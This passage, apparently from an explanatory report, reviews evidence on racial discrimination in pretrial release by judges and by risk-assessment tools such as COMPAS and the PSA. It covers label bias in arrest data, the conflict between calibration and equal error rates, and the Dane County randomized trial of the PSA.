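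White defendants were released more often than Black defendants, by about four percentage points among people who would have caused no trouble and six points among people who would have caused trouble. The average gap, weighted by the size of the two groups, is 4.7 points. Comparing defendants within the same courtroom and period lowers the estimate to 4.2 points, or 62 percent of the total gap of 6.8 points. Arnold and colleagues attribute that share to discrimination and the rest to differences in risk. Eliminating the part due to discrimination would have required releasing about 2,600 more Black defendants a year or jailing that many more white defendants.

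This was the lowest of their three main estimates. Two simpler ways of extending the trend both gave 5.4 points, or 79 percent of the gap. If the white average is right, the average for Black defendants would have to be 51.6 percent instead of 43.6 for discrimination to disappear. The researchers also calculated a range of possible answers without extending any trend, and got 4 to 7 points using only the results of judges who release about 90 percent of defendants. When they allowed each judge's behavior to change over time, the estimates stayed similar but became too imprecise to rule out zero, which weakens the evidence.

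The evidence from New York also casts doubt on the idea that inexperience causes the bias. Judges appointed there during the study period discriminated less than longer-serving judges, the opposite of the pattern in Miami.

### Hostility, error and accurate inference

Judges can discriminate in this sense even if they have no hostility and make no mistakes about group averages. Suppose a judge correctly believes that Black defendants have higher average rates of misconduct, but has trouble telling which individuals are risky. If the judge relies on the average, the judge will jail some Black defendants who would have been released if they were white. Economists call this statistical discrimination. The marginal test does not detect it because the judge applies the same standard to everyone, but it is illegal for judges to discriminate by race even when race helps predict risk.

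To separate statistical discrimination from bias, Arnold and colleagues modeled judges' decisions. Bias in their model includes both hostility and mistaken beliefs, which they couldn't distinguish with their data. They estimated that among defendants at the margin, about 65 percent of white defendants and 58 percent of Black defendants would commit misconduct. That difference suggests bias, but it is much smaller than in Miami and Philadelphia and is barely statistically significant.

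The model also suggests that judges were worse at telling risky defendants from safe ones when the defendants were Black. Surprisingly, this narrowed the gap, because a judge who can't tell how risky a particular defendant is relies on the group's average risk, and that average was low enough for release.

Because these causes interact, the study can't divide the 4.2 points among them. The model starts with a gap of 4.7 points. Removing bias by raising Black defendants' release rates reverses the gap, so that it favors Black defendants by 4.2 points. Lowering white defendants' release rates instead almost eliminates the gap. But if judges also become equally good at assessing risk in both groups, a gap of 3.9 to 6.2 points returns, all of it due to accurate inference from group averages. Correcting judges' beliefs about Black defendants would therefore not guarantee equal treatment of people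 who would behave alike.

A court could also target the judges with the largest gaps, since judges with large gaps in the first half of their cases tended to have large gaps in the second half. In the researchers' simulations, imposing release quotas by race on the 20 percent of judges with the largest estimated gaps reduced average discrimination by 36 percent. The simulations did not account for whether such quotas would be legal.

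### Algorithms by the same measure

A score that leaves out race keeps hostility and mistaken beliefs about race out of the forecast. It can still treat people of different races differently when they would behave alike, because the other information it uses, such as prior convictions, may differ by race. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, measured this on the same New York cases. They built one algorithm with boosted decision trees, as Kleinberg and colleagues had done, and a simpler one with regression, inspired by a widely used pretrial tool. Each algorithm recommended release for 73 percent of defendants, the share who actually went free.

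| Who decides | Total gap in release rates | Gap among people who would behave alike |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 6.8 points | 4.2 points |
| Regression | about 9.1 points | 6.7 points |
| Boosted decision trees | 10.4 points | 7.9 points |

By this measure, both algorithms discriminated more than the judges did. The comparison combines results from two papers, but they use the same cases and outcomes and essentially the same method. In the earlier New York simulation, replacing judges with an algorithm barely changed the racial make-up of the jailed group. One possible reason for the difference is that the earlier algorithm predicted only missed court dates, while these two also predicted new arrests.

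For the boosted trees, the racial gap in release recommendations was clearest among people who would have missed court or been arrested again. Among people who would have done neither, Black defendants were also less likely to be recommended for release, but that difference could have been due to chance. The result is therefore less worrying if the main goal is to stop jailing harmless people. The overall gap persisted across a wide range of release rates and became statistically undetectable only when the algorithm released almost everyone.

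### Removing the gap from a score

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, trace such gaps to the facts that go into a score and show how to remove the gaps. Suppose that, among people who would behave the same way, Black defendants average 0.3 more prior convictions because police and prosecutors treated them more harshly in the past. If the score adds 5 percentage points of risk for each conviction, this raises Black defendants' scores by an average of 1.5 points. The total gap is the sum of these differences across every fact in the score.

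The remedy is to subtract 0.3 from each Black defendant's count of convictions, adjust every other fact the same way, and build a new score from the adjusted facts. The researchers again used differences in judges' leniency to estimate the averages for people whose behavior nobody observed.

*Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024 manuscript) reports that in New York, a conventional score rated Black defendants 2.5 percentage points, or 8 percent, riskier than white defendants who would have behaved the same way. Nearly all the inputs to the score contributed to this gap. The gap is in predicted risk, so it isn't comparable with the gaps in release rates. The new score had no such gap, and its average squared error, a measure of how far predictions miss, was 12.1 percent lower. Accuracy improved because the new score corrected for the missing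 outcomes of jailed people, so the result does not mean that removing a racial gap by itself makes forecasts more accurate.

To use the adjusted score, a court would have to enter each defendant's race, and a Black and a white defendant with identical records would get different scores. Arnold and colleagues say the adjusted score's legal standing is unclear. A conventional score could face a legal challenge for its unequal effects, and the adjusted score could face one for explicitly using race.

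### Disputes about the measurements

Some economists define bias more narrowly. Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2020), as Arnold and colleagues describe their view, would call a judge biased only for applying different standards to Black and white defendants who are alike in every other respect the judge can see. Arnold and colleagues reply that this definition would excuse a judge who treats crack cases more harshly than powder cocaine cases, even if the type of drug doesn't predict behavior on release and the harsher treatment falls mostly on Black defendants. Their broader measure follows the legal doctrine of disparate impact, which considers a practice's effects regardless of intent.

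Accounting for defendants' charges and records only modestly changes estimates of racial discrimination by judges. In Miami and Philadelphia, the estimate barely changed when researchers weighted Black defendants to match white defendants' recorded characteristics. In New York, a similar adjustment reduced the estimate by 17 percent, from 4.2 to about 3.5 percentage points.

All these studies also depend on recorded misconduct. Label bias in arrests would make the studies overestimate Black defendants' risk and therefore underestimate discrimination by judges. The New York results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, which depend less on the police. Judges may also care more about violence than about other misconduct, but counting only new violent arrests raised the estimate of discrimination to 6.8 points. Judges may also set bail too high for Black defendants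 because they overestimate what those defendants can pay. When the researchers looked only at release on recognizance, discrimination still accounted for 3.2 points of a 5.8-point gap.

A more technical objection applies mainly to the marginal test, which assumes that a lenient judge releases everyone a stricter judge would. Suppose the lenient judge releases 15 people the strict judge would jail, three of whom are rearrested, but jails five people the strict judge would release, two of whom would have been rearrested. The lenient judge has ten more releases and one more rearrest than the strict judge. Comparing these totals gives a marginal rearrest rate of 10 percent, although the rate among the 15 people was 20 percent. Errors like this could help explain the strangely low rate among marginal Black defendants in Miami and Philadelphia.

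There is good reason to doubt the assumption that judges rank defendants alike. The Harris County magistrates in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* often disagreed about similar defendants, and statistical tests clearly reject the assumption in New York. The 2018 study relaxed it by allowing for judges who rank Black defendants differently from white ones, but still assumed that judges agree within each race. The 2022 estimate of 4.2 points doesn't rely on the assumption, but it does assume that the trend across judges extends smoothly to full release. Arnold and colleagues found bias at the margin in their New York model both with the assumption (10.5 points) and without it (7.4 points), though the first estimate was less precise.

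### Would a score discriminate less?

Scores look less biased than judges under the narrow definition. A score that leaves out race gives the same result to any two people with the same recorded facts. New York judges released white defendants 5.2 percentage points more often than Black defendants with similar charges and records, though some of that difference may reflect real signs of risk that judges saw in court. A score with a single cutoff also passes the marginal test if it is calibrated, because Black and white defendants at the cutoff then have the same risk.

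Under the broader definition, which compares people who would behave alike, New York's judges produced a racial gap of 4.2 points, while conventional algorithms produced gaps of 6.7 to 7.9 points. The researchers' method for removing the gap requires the score to use race. A race-blind score would treat identical records identically, but this evidence does not show that it would treat Black and white defendants who would behave the same way more equally than New York's judges did.

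## Do scores carry over bias from police and court records?

Police and court records can bias a race-blind score in two ways. First, the score counts the defendant's past record. If police have watched one neighborhood more closely than another for years, its residents have longer records for the same conduct, so they get more points. Second, researchers use records of what happened after release to set the points and test the score. If the outcome they measure is arrest, closer policing also makes the same residents look more dangerous after release. This second problem, called label bias, can affect even a score that ignores criminal history.

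*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2025) discusses a study of the risk tool that federal probation officers use. Black people had higher average scores, and criminal history explained 66 percent of the difference. The study's researchers thought bias was unlikely because they did not regard a criminal record as a stand-in for race. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that a record partly reflects how police treated someone. The 66 percent figure does not separate the effect of policing from that of conduct. Some of the remaining difference may be due to age rather than policing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that Black defendants tend to be younger than white defendants and that tools like the PSA add points for youth.

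### Equal conduct, unequal scores

In a hypothetical example, two neighborhoods each have 1,000 people on pretrial release, and 300 people in each commit a new crime before their cases end. Police catch half of them in the lightly policed neighborhood and two-thirds in the heavily policed one. A score based on past convictions rates everyone high or low. Because of earlier policing, twice as many people in the heavily policed neighborhood have records that earn a high score.

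| | Lightly policed | Heavily policed |
|---|---|---|
| People with a high score | 250 | 500 |
| – with a new arrest | 75 (30%) | 150 (30%) |
| – who committed a new crime | 150 (60%) | 225 (45%) |
| People with a low score | 750 | 500 |
| – with a new arrest | 75 (10%) | 50 (10%) |
| – who committed a new crime | 150 (20%) | 75 (15%) |
| **Everyone with a new arrest** | **150 (15%)** | **200 (20%)** |
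| **Everyone who committed a new crime** | **300 (30%)** | **300 (30%)** |

A researcher using court records can fill in only the rows about arrests. In both neighborhoods, 30 percent of high scorers and 10 percent of low scorers have a new arrest, so the score is perfectly calibrated and would pass the usual test for bias. But the court would treat 500 people as high risk in one neighborhood and 250 in the other, even though equal numbers committed crimes. High scorers in the heavily policed neighborhood are also less likely to commit a crime than those in the other, because people there build up the same record with less crime.

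With a million defendants instead of 2,000, the researcher would measure the same 30 and 10 percent more precisely but still would not detect the problem.

More facts about each defendant can even make the score worse at predicting who will commit crimes. Suppose two men each have two past arrests. The first lives where police make an arrest for about one crime in four, so his record suggests roughly eight crimes. The second lives where they make an arrest for one in ten, so his record suggests roughly 20. A score that also used their addresses would correctly rate the first man as more likely to be arrested again. But he has probably committed fewer crimes, and if neighborhood has little effect on how people behave, he will probably commit fewer in future.

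*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) works out when researchers should leave a fact such as neighborhood out of a risk score. Omitting the fact gives better forecasts of crime and worse forecasts of arrest if it goes with more arrests but less crime, or with fewer arrests but more crime, among people who are alike in every other fact the score uses. The proof assumes that predicted risk changes linearly with the extra fact. In the paper's simulation, omitting neighborhood improved forecasts of crime when neighborhood had only a weak effect on behavior.

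Nobody can apply this rule using arrest records alone. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried it on 25,918 felony cases from a large county from 2013 to 2019. The data included new arrests but not actual offending, so they simulated offending under a range of assumptions about how much neighborhood matters. Whether to include location depended on the assumption. The PSA already leaves location out, which seems wise on this reasoning, but it still uses convictions, pending charges and past jail sentences.

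### Drug arrests, violent arrests and missed hearings

Arrests are a more misleading measure of crime for some offenses than for others. Police discover most drug crimes by looking for them, so the number they find depends heavily on where they look. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite national survey data in which Black people made up an estimated 12.5 percent of illegal drug users but 29 percent of drug arrests. Black and white people were about equally likely to use marijuana illegally, yet police arrested Black people for possession at about twice the rate as white people.

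These comparisons don't give the exact size of the distortion, because a count of users ignores how often and how openly people use drugs, and the arrests include dealers. However, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues describe a Seattle study that also found a racial disparity in arrests for dealing. The study used surveys and direct observation to estimate the race of people delivering drugs. Police had concentrated their resources in certain areas, and Black people who delivered drugs were more likely to be arrested than white people who did.

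Drug cases are common enough to affect a score that predicts any new arrest. DeMichele, Tueller and colleagues (2023) found in *Validation and Predictive Bias Testing of the Public Safety Assessment* that a drug offense was the most serious charge in 19 percent of the Fulton County bookings they studied.

Many researchers have treated arrests for violent crimes as a nearly unbiased measure of violent crime, because these crimes usually have a victim who can call the police and officers have less freedom to ignore them. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) tested that assumption on about 3.5 million incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both listed as Black or white. The table gives the share of incidents that led to an arrest.

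| Offense | White offender | Black offender |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| All five | 56% | 42% |

In these records, police arrested Black offenders less often for every offense, with large gaps for robbery and assault. Critics of scores usually assume that police arrest Black offenders more readily.

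Much of the gap reflects where the crimes happened. In Memphis, 26 percent of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89 percent of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54 percent led to an arrest, and 57 percent of the offenders were Black. Police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates within each area, but when the two areas are combined, the arrest rate is 15 points higher for white offenders. Fogliato and colleagues suggest two explanations. Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, which would lower arrests of Black offenders because most violent crime is between people of the same race. Residents who distrust the police may also be less willing to help them make an arrest.

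On these figures, a score that predicts violent arrests would understate violence by Black defendants relative to white defendants. The distortion should be larger in a score built from many places, such as the PSA, than in one built for a single county, because much of the gap comes from differences between places. But Fogliato and colleagues could not isolate the effect of race. When they adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, the estimated effect was small, and its size and direction changed with the mix of cases. Their records also omit unreported crimes, rely on victims' descriptions of offenders, and mostly count Hispanic people as white.

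A national survey of crime victims counts some crimes that were not reported to police. In *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018*, Beck (2021) compared victims' descriptions of offenders with arrests for the same year. Black people made up 36 percent of both offenders and arrestees for serious violent crimes other than murder. For all nonfatal violence, they made up 29 percent of offenders and 33 percent of arrestees, a difference that could be due to chance. Hispanic people made up 16 percent of offenders in serious violence but 21 percent of arrestees, though some victims may not have recognized an offender as Hispanic.

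Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate than others. Beck's figures are evidence of a higher rate for violent crime, since Black people were 12.5 percent of the population. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's stronger point is that studies which account for poverty and neighborhood conditions do not support such a difference. That matters for understanding why violence happens and how to prevent it, but a court estimating how many released people will hurt someone needs the overall rate, whatever its causes. Beck's survey doesn't give that rate either, because it covers offenders in general and not people awaiting trial.

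Arrests for violent crimes are also a misleading measure of violence for a reason that has little to do with race. Averaged across the 16 states, police made an arrest in about 29 percent of reported rapes, compared with 73 percent of murders. Fogliato and colleagues point out that a score trained on arrests will therefore underestimate the danger from people who commit rape.

Police don't have to detect missed hearings, because the court knows who failed to appear. But a score that predicts missed hearings can still carry over bias from its inputs, since the PSA's failure-to-appear scale counts prior convictions and pending charges.

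### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known debate over racial bias in risk scores mostly treated arrests as an accurate measure of crime. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organization ProPublica, examined COMPAS scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. It checked who faced new charges within two years, which is much longer than most people spend awaiting trial.

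Of the people COMPAS rated likely to reoffend, 61 percent were arrested again. The overall error rate was about the same for Black and white defendants, but among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants likely to reoffend almost twice as often as white defendants. It also wrongly rated white defendants low risk more often than Black defendants. Compared with white defendants of the same age and sex with similar criminal histories and later offending, Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score.

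Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS and is now called Equivant, disputed the analysis. Its researchers and other critics argued that unequal error rates do not show bias. They considered a score fair if Black and white people with the same score reoffend equally often. According to Fogliato and colleagues, COMPAS met that standard.

In a 2019 paper cited by Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, Matias Barenstein found a mistake in ProPublica's data. ProPublica had applied its two-year cutoff only to people who did not reoffend. If COMPAS scored 100 people one year before the records end, and 20 of them were arrested again during that year, the dataset would include those 20 and leave out the other 80 because their two years were not yet up.

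This makes reoffending look more common than it was. It also raises the measured share of high scorers who reoffended, a figure central to Northpointe's defense, though it may do so for both races. ProPublica's main finding should be less affected, because it compares people who did not reoffend, and the dataset applied the cutoff correctly to them. Fogliato and colleagues see a deeper problem in later research, much of which used the same dataset to equalize error rates between races while treating new arrests as an accurate record of who had committed a crime.

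### Why both sides could be right

Northpointe measured what share of people with high scores reoffended, while ProPublica measured what share of people who did not reoffend had high scores, so both measurements can be correct.

In a hypothetical example, two groups each contain 1,000 released people. Half of the first group and 30 percent of the second will be arrested again. A score flags some people in each group as high risk. In both groups, 60 percent of the flagged people will be arrested again, and the score fails to flag 40 percent of those who will be.

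| | Base rate of 50% | Base rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who will have a new arrest | 500 | 300 |
| – flagged | 300 | 180 |
| People who will not | 500 | 700 |
| – flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 300 |
| **False positive rate** | **200 of 500 (40%)** | **120 of 700 (17%)** |

A flag indicates the same level of risk in both groups, as Northpointe wanted. But among people who will stay out of trouble, those in the first group are more than twice as likely to be flagged, which is the kind of gap ProPublica found.

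The same result follows for any numbers. Write *p* for the base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of flagged people who have a new arrest, and FNR (false negative rate) for the share of future arrests that the score misses. In a group of *N* people, *Np* will have a new arrest, and the score flags *Np*(1 − FNR) of them. For each person flagged correctly, (1 − PPV)/PPV people get a flag wrongly. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the *N*(1 − *p*) people who will have no new arrest gives the false positive rate (FPR):

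FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

With a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4, the false positive rate is 1 × 0.667 × 0.6, or 40 percent, when *p* is 0.5. When *p* is 0.3, it is 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.6, or about 17 percent. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ unless every flag is correct. Alexandra Chouldechova, who later worked with Fogliato on the arrest study, published this formula during the dispute. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, proves a similar result for scores with many levels. Such a score can be calibrated for two groups and have balanced errors only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

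A court could force the false positive rates to match, but lowering the first group's rate from 40 to 17 percent while keeping the PPV at 60 percent would mean missing about 74 percent of that group's future arrests instead of 40 percent. If the score still missed only 40 percent, its PPV would have to rise to 78 percent, which would take a much better score.

The false positive rate is also a flawed measure of fairness. Suppose police arrest 300 more people from the first group, all harmless and with low scores. The group's false positive rate falls from 40 percent to 25 percent, because the 200 people wrongly flagged are now counted among 800 people who will not be arrested again, rather than 500. The rate falls even though nobody who was flagged is better off and 300 more people have been arrested.

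Calibration has a defect too, because it can't separate the effects of policing and conduct when researchers calculate it from arrests. The score for the two neighborhoods was perfectly calibrated on arrests, but its false positive rate was 21 percent in the lightly policed neighborhood and 44 percent in the heavily policed one. False positive rates calculated from arrests can't separate the two causes either, because the formula produces a gap whenever recorded base rates differ, whatever the cause.

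### How the PSA performs by race

Few courts use COMPAS before trial, so tests of the PSA are more relevant to bail. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research summarizes several that used local records.

| Place and year of study | Cases | New arrests | Missed court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, 2018 | over 168,000 | Predicted equally well for Black and white people | Black people scored lower than white people who missed court equally often |
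| Harris County, Texas, 2020 | over 60,000 | Predicted equally well | Racial differences, either small or inconsistent in direction |
| McLean County, Illinois, 2020 | over 6,000 | Weak evidence of equal performance | Weak evidence of equal performance |
| Lucas County, Ohio, 2021 | nearly 50,000 | Predicted equally well | Same score meant different risks for Black and white people |
| Kane County, Illinois, 2021 | over 13,000 | Modest differences in accuracy | Modest differences in accuracy |
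| Fulton County, Georgia, 2023 | 20,209 | No sign that people of color scored too high | No sign that people of color scored too high |

The clearest racial problems involve missed court, the outcome that depends least on police. In Kentucky, the scores understated Black defendants' chance of missing court compared with white defendants'. In Lucas County, the same was true at low scores, but at the highest scores Black defendants missed court less often than white defendants with the same score. A rule that restricts only the highest scorers would therefore be too harsh on Black defendants there. False positives were also more common among Black defendants in Lucas County, although the formula implies that such a gap is likely wherever recorded base rates differ.

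In Kane County, accuracy differed between Black and white people on all three of the PSA's scales, but some measures favored one group and some the other. The researchers found no evidence that the PSA was racially unfair there, but could not confirm that it was fair. They also lacked statewide criminal records, so they missed some new arrests.

Fulton County's result is the most favorable, but the comparison was broad. About 85 percent of the people booked there were people of color, a category that included everyone whose records didn't list them only as white. DeMichele and colleagues compared that whole group with white defendants. People of color had higher recorded rates of missed court and new arrests, and their scores did not exaggerate those rates. Arnold Ventures, whose predecessor paid for the PSA's development, also paid for this study. That isn't a reason to dismiss it, but independent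 replication would be useful.

All these studies compare scores with recorded outcomes, as the researcher in the two neighborhoods did. They are good evidence that the PSA does not greatly exaggerate Black defendants' chances of a new arrest, but they can't show whether it exaggerates their chances of committing a new crime. They also cover only people whom judges released, so they could miss a problem with the scores of those who stayed in jail.

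Equal accuracy is less reassuring when accuracy is low. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Research Summary* (2021) reports that the PSA's AUC ranges from 0.55, only slightly better than guessing, to 0.68 across places and scales.

Tests of other tools have given similar results. NAPSA's *Pretrial Assessments*, a review by an association of pretrial agencies, reports no racial bias in Colorado's tool, the federal pretrial tool or one in El Paso. It reports a racial disparity in the tool used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, again for missed court dates but not for new arrests. Where researchers found problems, they recommended adjusting the tool and retesting it instead of abandoning it.

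### Forgetting old convictions and changing the outcome

A court can reduce bias in the inputs by ignoring older records. The PSA counts convictions and jail sentences from a person's whole adult life, and these account for up to 6 of the 13 possible points for risk of a new arrest. A 45-year-old whose only record is a felony conviction at 20, followed by a year in jail, gets 3 points and a scaled score of 3. If the PSA counted only the last ten years, he would get no points and a scaled score of 1.

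In 2023, DeMichele, Inkpen and two co-authors used jail records from a large jurisdiction to test time limits on the criminal history counted by the scale that predicts new arrests. The limits ranged from one to ten years. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, shorter limits reduced the share of Black people who scored as high risk, and the scale predicted new arrests as well as before.

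Limiting how far back a tool counts convictions doesn't require the court to know anyone's race, and it doesn't reduce accuracy, even when accuracy is measured by new arrests. If old convictions add nothing to the forecast, there is little reason to count them, whether or not they reflect police bias. But a short limit still counts recent convictions that result from unequal policing, and the tool still predicts new arrests. The finding comes from one jurisdiction, so other counties should check it against their own records.

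Changing the outcome a score predicts is a more direct response to label bias. A score could leave out new drug arrests, where the evidence of unequal policing is strongest, and predict only violence or missed court. Violent arrests are closer to what judges fear, and nationally they match victims' reports fairly well for Black offenders. But they are rare, so forecasts of them draw on fewer cases and are less certain. Missed hearings are common and don't depend on detection by police, but results from Kentucky and Lucas County show that the same score for missing court can still mean different things for defendants of different races.

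### The cost of fairness constraints

Researchers can also constrain a score to give equal results across groups. Demographic parity requires the score to rate the same share of each group as high risk. Equalized odds requires it to have the same false positive and false negative rates for each group. Critics say such constraints make forecasts less accurate, which leads courts to release more people who will commit crimes.

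Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that the drawbacks of making algorithms fairer are overstated. In ProPublica's COMPAS data, counting scores of 6 to 10 as high risk, they found that COMPAS had rated Black people high risk about 2.1 times as often as others. A standard regression they trained on the same data did so about 2.7 times as often. They conclude that common models amplify the bias in the data used to train them.

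As the article describes it, the regression was trained to reproduce ratings that COMPAS had already given, so it does not show that COMPAS amplified bias in arrest records. Yes-or-no ratings also tend to exaggerate differences. If COMPAS gave a high rating to 55 percent of people with a certain record, a model that picks the more likely rating would give a high rating to all of them.

The researchers then imposed demographic parity and checked the ratings against new offenses recorded over two years. They use "false positive" inconsistently, but their discussion of who is harmed implies the following counts.

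| | Standard model | Model with equal ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Black people wrongly rated high risk | 63 | 2 |
| Black people wrongly rated low risk | 107 | 250 |
| Others wrongly rated high risk | 27 | 1 |
| Others wrongly rated low risk | 124 | 171 |
| **All errors** | **321** | **424** |

The constrained model rarely rated people high risk by mistake, but it missed many more who had a new offense on record. It seems to have achieved equality largely by rating hardly anyone high risk. That may be a reasonable policy for a court that wants to detain few people, but the court wouldn't need an algorithm to adopt it.

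Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that these are errors in predicting arrests. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, some of the 250 Black people in the table's second row may be no more dangerous than others who avoided arrest. A model that predicts arrests less accurately could then predict crime just as well, or better. The argument is sound in principle, and equal ratings would be correct in the example of the two neighborhoods. The article does not test whether the argument holds in Broward County, because nobody has data on who actually committed crimes there.

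Whether scores carry over bias from police records probably depends on the offense. For drug crimes, the evidence suggests that arrests exaggerate the difference in offending between Black and white people, so a correction should lower Black defendants' predicted risk. For robbery and assault, Fogliato and colleagues found that police arrested Black offenders less often than white offenders, so the same correction could make forecasts of violence less accurate. A single constraint on a score for "any new arrest" would apply the same adjustment to drug and violent crimes.

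Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also make an argument that doesn't require guessing about hidden crime. They cite research by Emily Black and colleagues, who found that there are usually many models that predict an outcome about equally well but treat groups differently. A developer can search among those models for the one with the smallest racial gap. For example, scores based on the shorter look-back period put fewer Black people in the high range and predicted arrests just as well. A county that uses a score can look for such alternatives with the records it already has.

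## What do judges do when they are given a score?

Judges who are given a risk score can ignore it. The surest way to learn what effect the score has is to show it to judges in a random selection of cases and withhold it in the rest. Researchers at Harvard and their partners have done this with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin, and in Utah.

### The Dane County trial

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court commissioners in Dane County received the PSA scores and recommendation in a random half of first appearance hearings. The prosecutor and defense lawyer saw them too. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results after two years of follow-up.

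Seeing the PSA changed some of the commissioners' decisions. The county's rule recommended cash bail starting at a score of 5 for risk of new arrest. When defendants had that score, commissioners granted a signature bond in 45 percent of cases with the PSA and 58 percent without it. Cash bail of $500 or less replaced most of the missing signature bonds.

Outcomes after the hearings were about the same in both halves. Defendants were arrested again in 28 percent of cases with the PSA and 27 percent without it, a difference that chance easily explains. Griffin and colleagues also found no significant difference in violent arrests, missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended or their measures of racial fairness. The PSA did not bring this county the drop in detention or the fairer treatment that supporters hoped for, but it also did no measurable harm.

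*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzes interim data on 1,891 first arrests. Its counts show how individual decisions could change without changing the totals.

| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Signature bonds, all defendants | 74.8% | 74.4% |
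| Signature bonds where the rule recommended one | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Signature bonds where the rule recommended cash bail | 56.7% | 48.4% |

Judges agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often. They became somewhat more lenient toward people recommended for a signature bond and somewhat harsher toward the rest. Per 1,000 hearings, this meant roughly 20 more signature bonds in the first group and 30 more cash bail orders in the second, so the changes mostly canceled out.

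*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes an earlier analysis of the trial that also found a negligible overall effect, although decisions for women were more lenient when judges saw the PSA. Women made up only about a fifth of the first arrests in the interim data, so the finding is weak evidence that the same would happen elsewhere.

The trial could understate the PSA's effect because the same judges decided cases with and without the printout. A judge who has read hundreds of printouts may start to apply the PSA's logic to the other cases as well. Judges can also react differently to a tool, so *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate additional judges with various biases and test how much the measured effect would change.

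### Why outcomes stayed the same

Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call their best guesses. One is that the PSA did not distinguish well between high-risk and low-risk defendants in Dane County. Among defendants who spent at least a day out of jail before their cases ended, those with high scores for failure to appear missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores. Results for new arrests were similar.

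The other explanation is that bail hardly affected what people did. The evaluators estimate that only about 5 percent of arrested people would do something like miss court or get arrested again on a signature bond but not on low cash bail. Imai and colleagues call these people "preventable." If that is right, a commissioner who moves 20 typical defendants from signature bonds to low cash bail changes the conduct of about one of them.

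A simpler reason is also that the changes in bail decisions were small. Suppose the PSA leads to 30 extra cash bail orders and 20 extra signature bonds per 1,000 hearings, and 5 percent of the people affected respond to bail. The extra cash bail prevents one or two arrests, and the extra signature bonds lead to about one more. Around 270 of the 1,000 defendants have a new arrest anyway, so no trial of this size could detect the difference. The result on rearrest is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if judges followed the PSA in every case.

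The 5 percent estimate matters more for the county's rule than for its score, because the rule recommended cash bail for more than a third of defendants. If bail changes so few people's conduct, a commissioner would have little reason to impose it, even with a perfect forecast of who will be arrested.

### Judge alone, judge with the score, score alone

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked whether judges made fewer mistakes with the PSA. They count cash bail as a mistake if the defendant would have attended court and avoided a new arrest on a signature bond, and a signature bond as a mistake if the defendant then misses court or is arrested again. Random assignment lets them measure this despite the selective labels problem.

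Researchers can measure how a score changes the number of mistakes judges make without knowing the total number of mistakes. In a hypothetical experiment, 2,000 defendants are randomly split into two groups of 1,000, and judges see the score for only one group. Without the score, judges give signature bonds to 750 people, of whom 600 return to court and 150 don't. With the score, they give them to 740, of whom 600 return and 140 don't. Because the split is random, each group should contain the same number of people who would return if released. If that number is 780, judges wrongly set bail for 180 people in each group, and if it is 800, they wrongly set it for 200. Either way, the score made no difference to unnecessary bail and prevented ten mistaken releases.

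The method assumes that the printout affects defendants only through the judge's decision, so defendants did not know whether the judge had seen it. In the real data, the rate of mistakes barely changed, whether the researchers counted missed court dates, new arrests or violent arrests.

No defendant in the trial had a decision made by the PSA alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how it would have done. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains that the records show who was right when the judge released someone for whom the PSA recommended cash bail, but not when the judge set cash bail for someone the PSA would have released. The second kind of disagreement occurred in 9.4 percent of Dane County cases without the printout. Per 100 cases without the printout, the PSA would have made 9.4 more mistakes than the judges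 on these defendants if all of them would have caused trouble, and 9.4 fewer if none would have. The range is therefore almost 19 points wide before researchers narrow it by combining the two halves of the trial and using what they know about each defendant.

The range was still narrow enough to show that the PSA alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than judges did, particularly on non-white defendants. Whether that makes it worse overall depends on how bad unnecessary bail is compared with a missed court date or an arrest. For missed court dates, judges did better overall if one unnecessary bail order was at least 1.63 times as bad as one missed date. For violent arrests, they did better overall if it was at least 0.35 times as bad as one arrest. The PSA alone was not clearly better at any weighting Ben-Michael and colleagues tried, from a hundredth to a hundred times.

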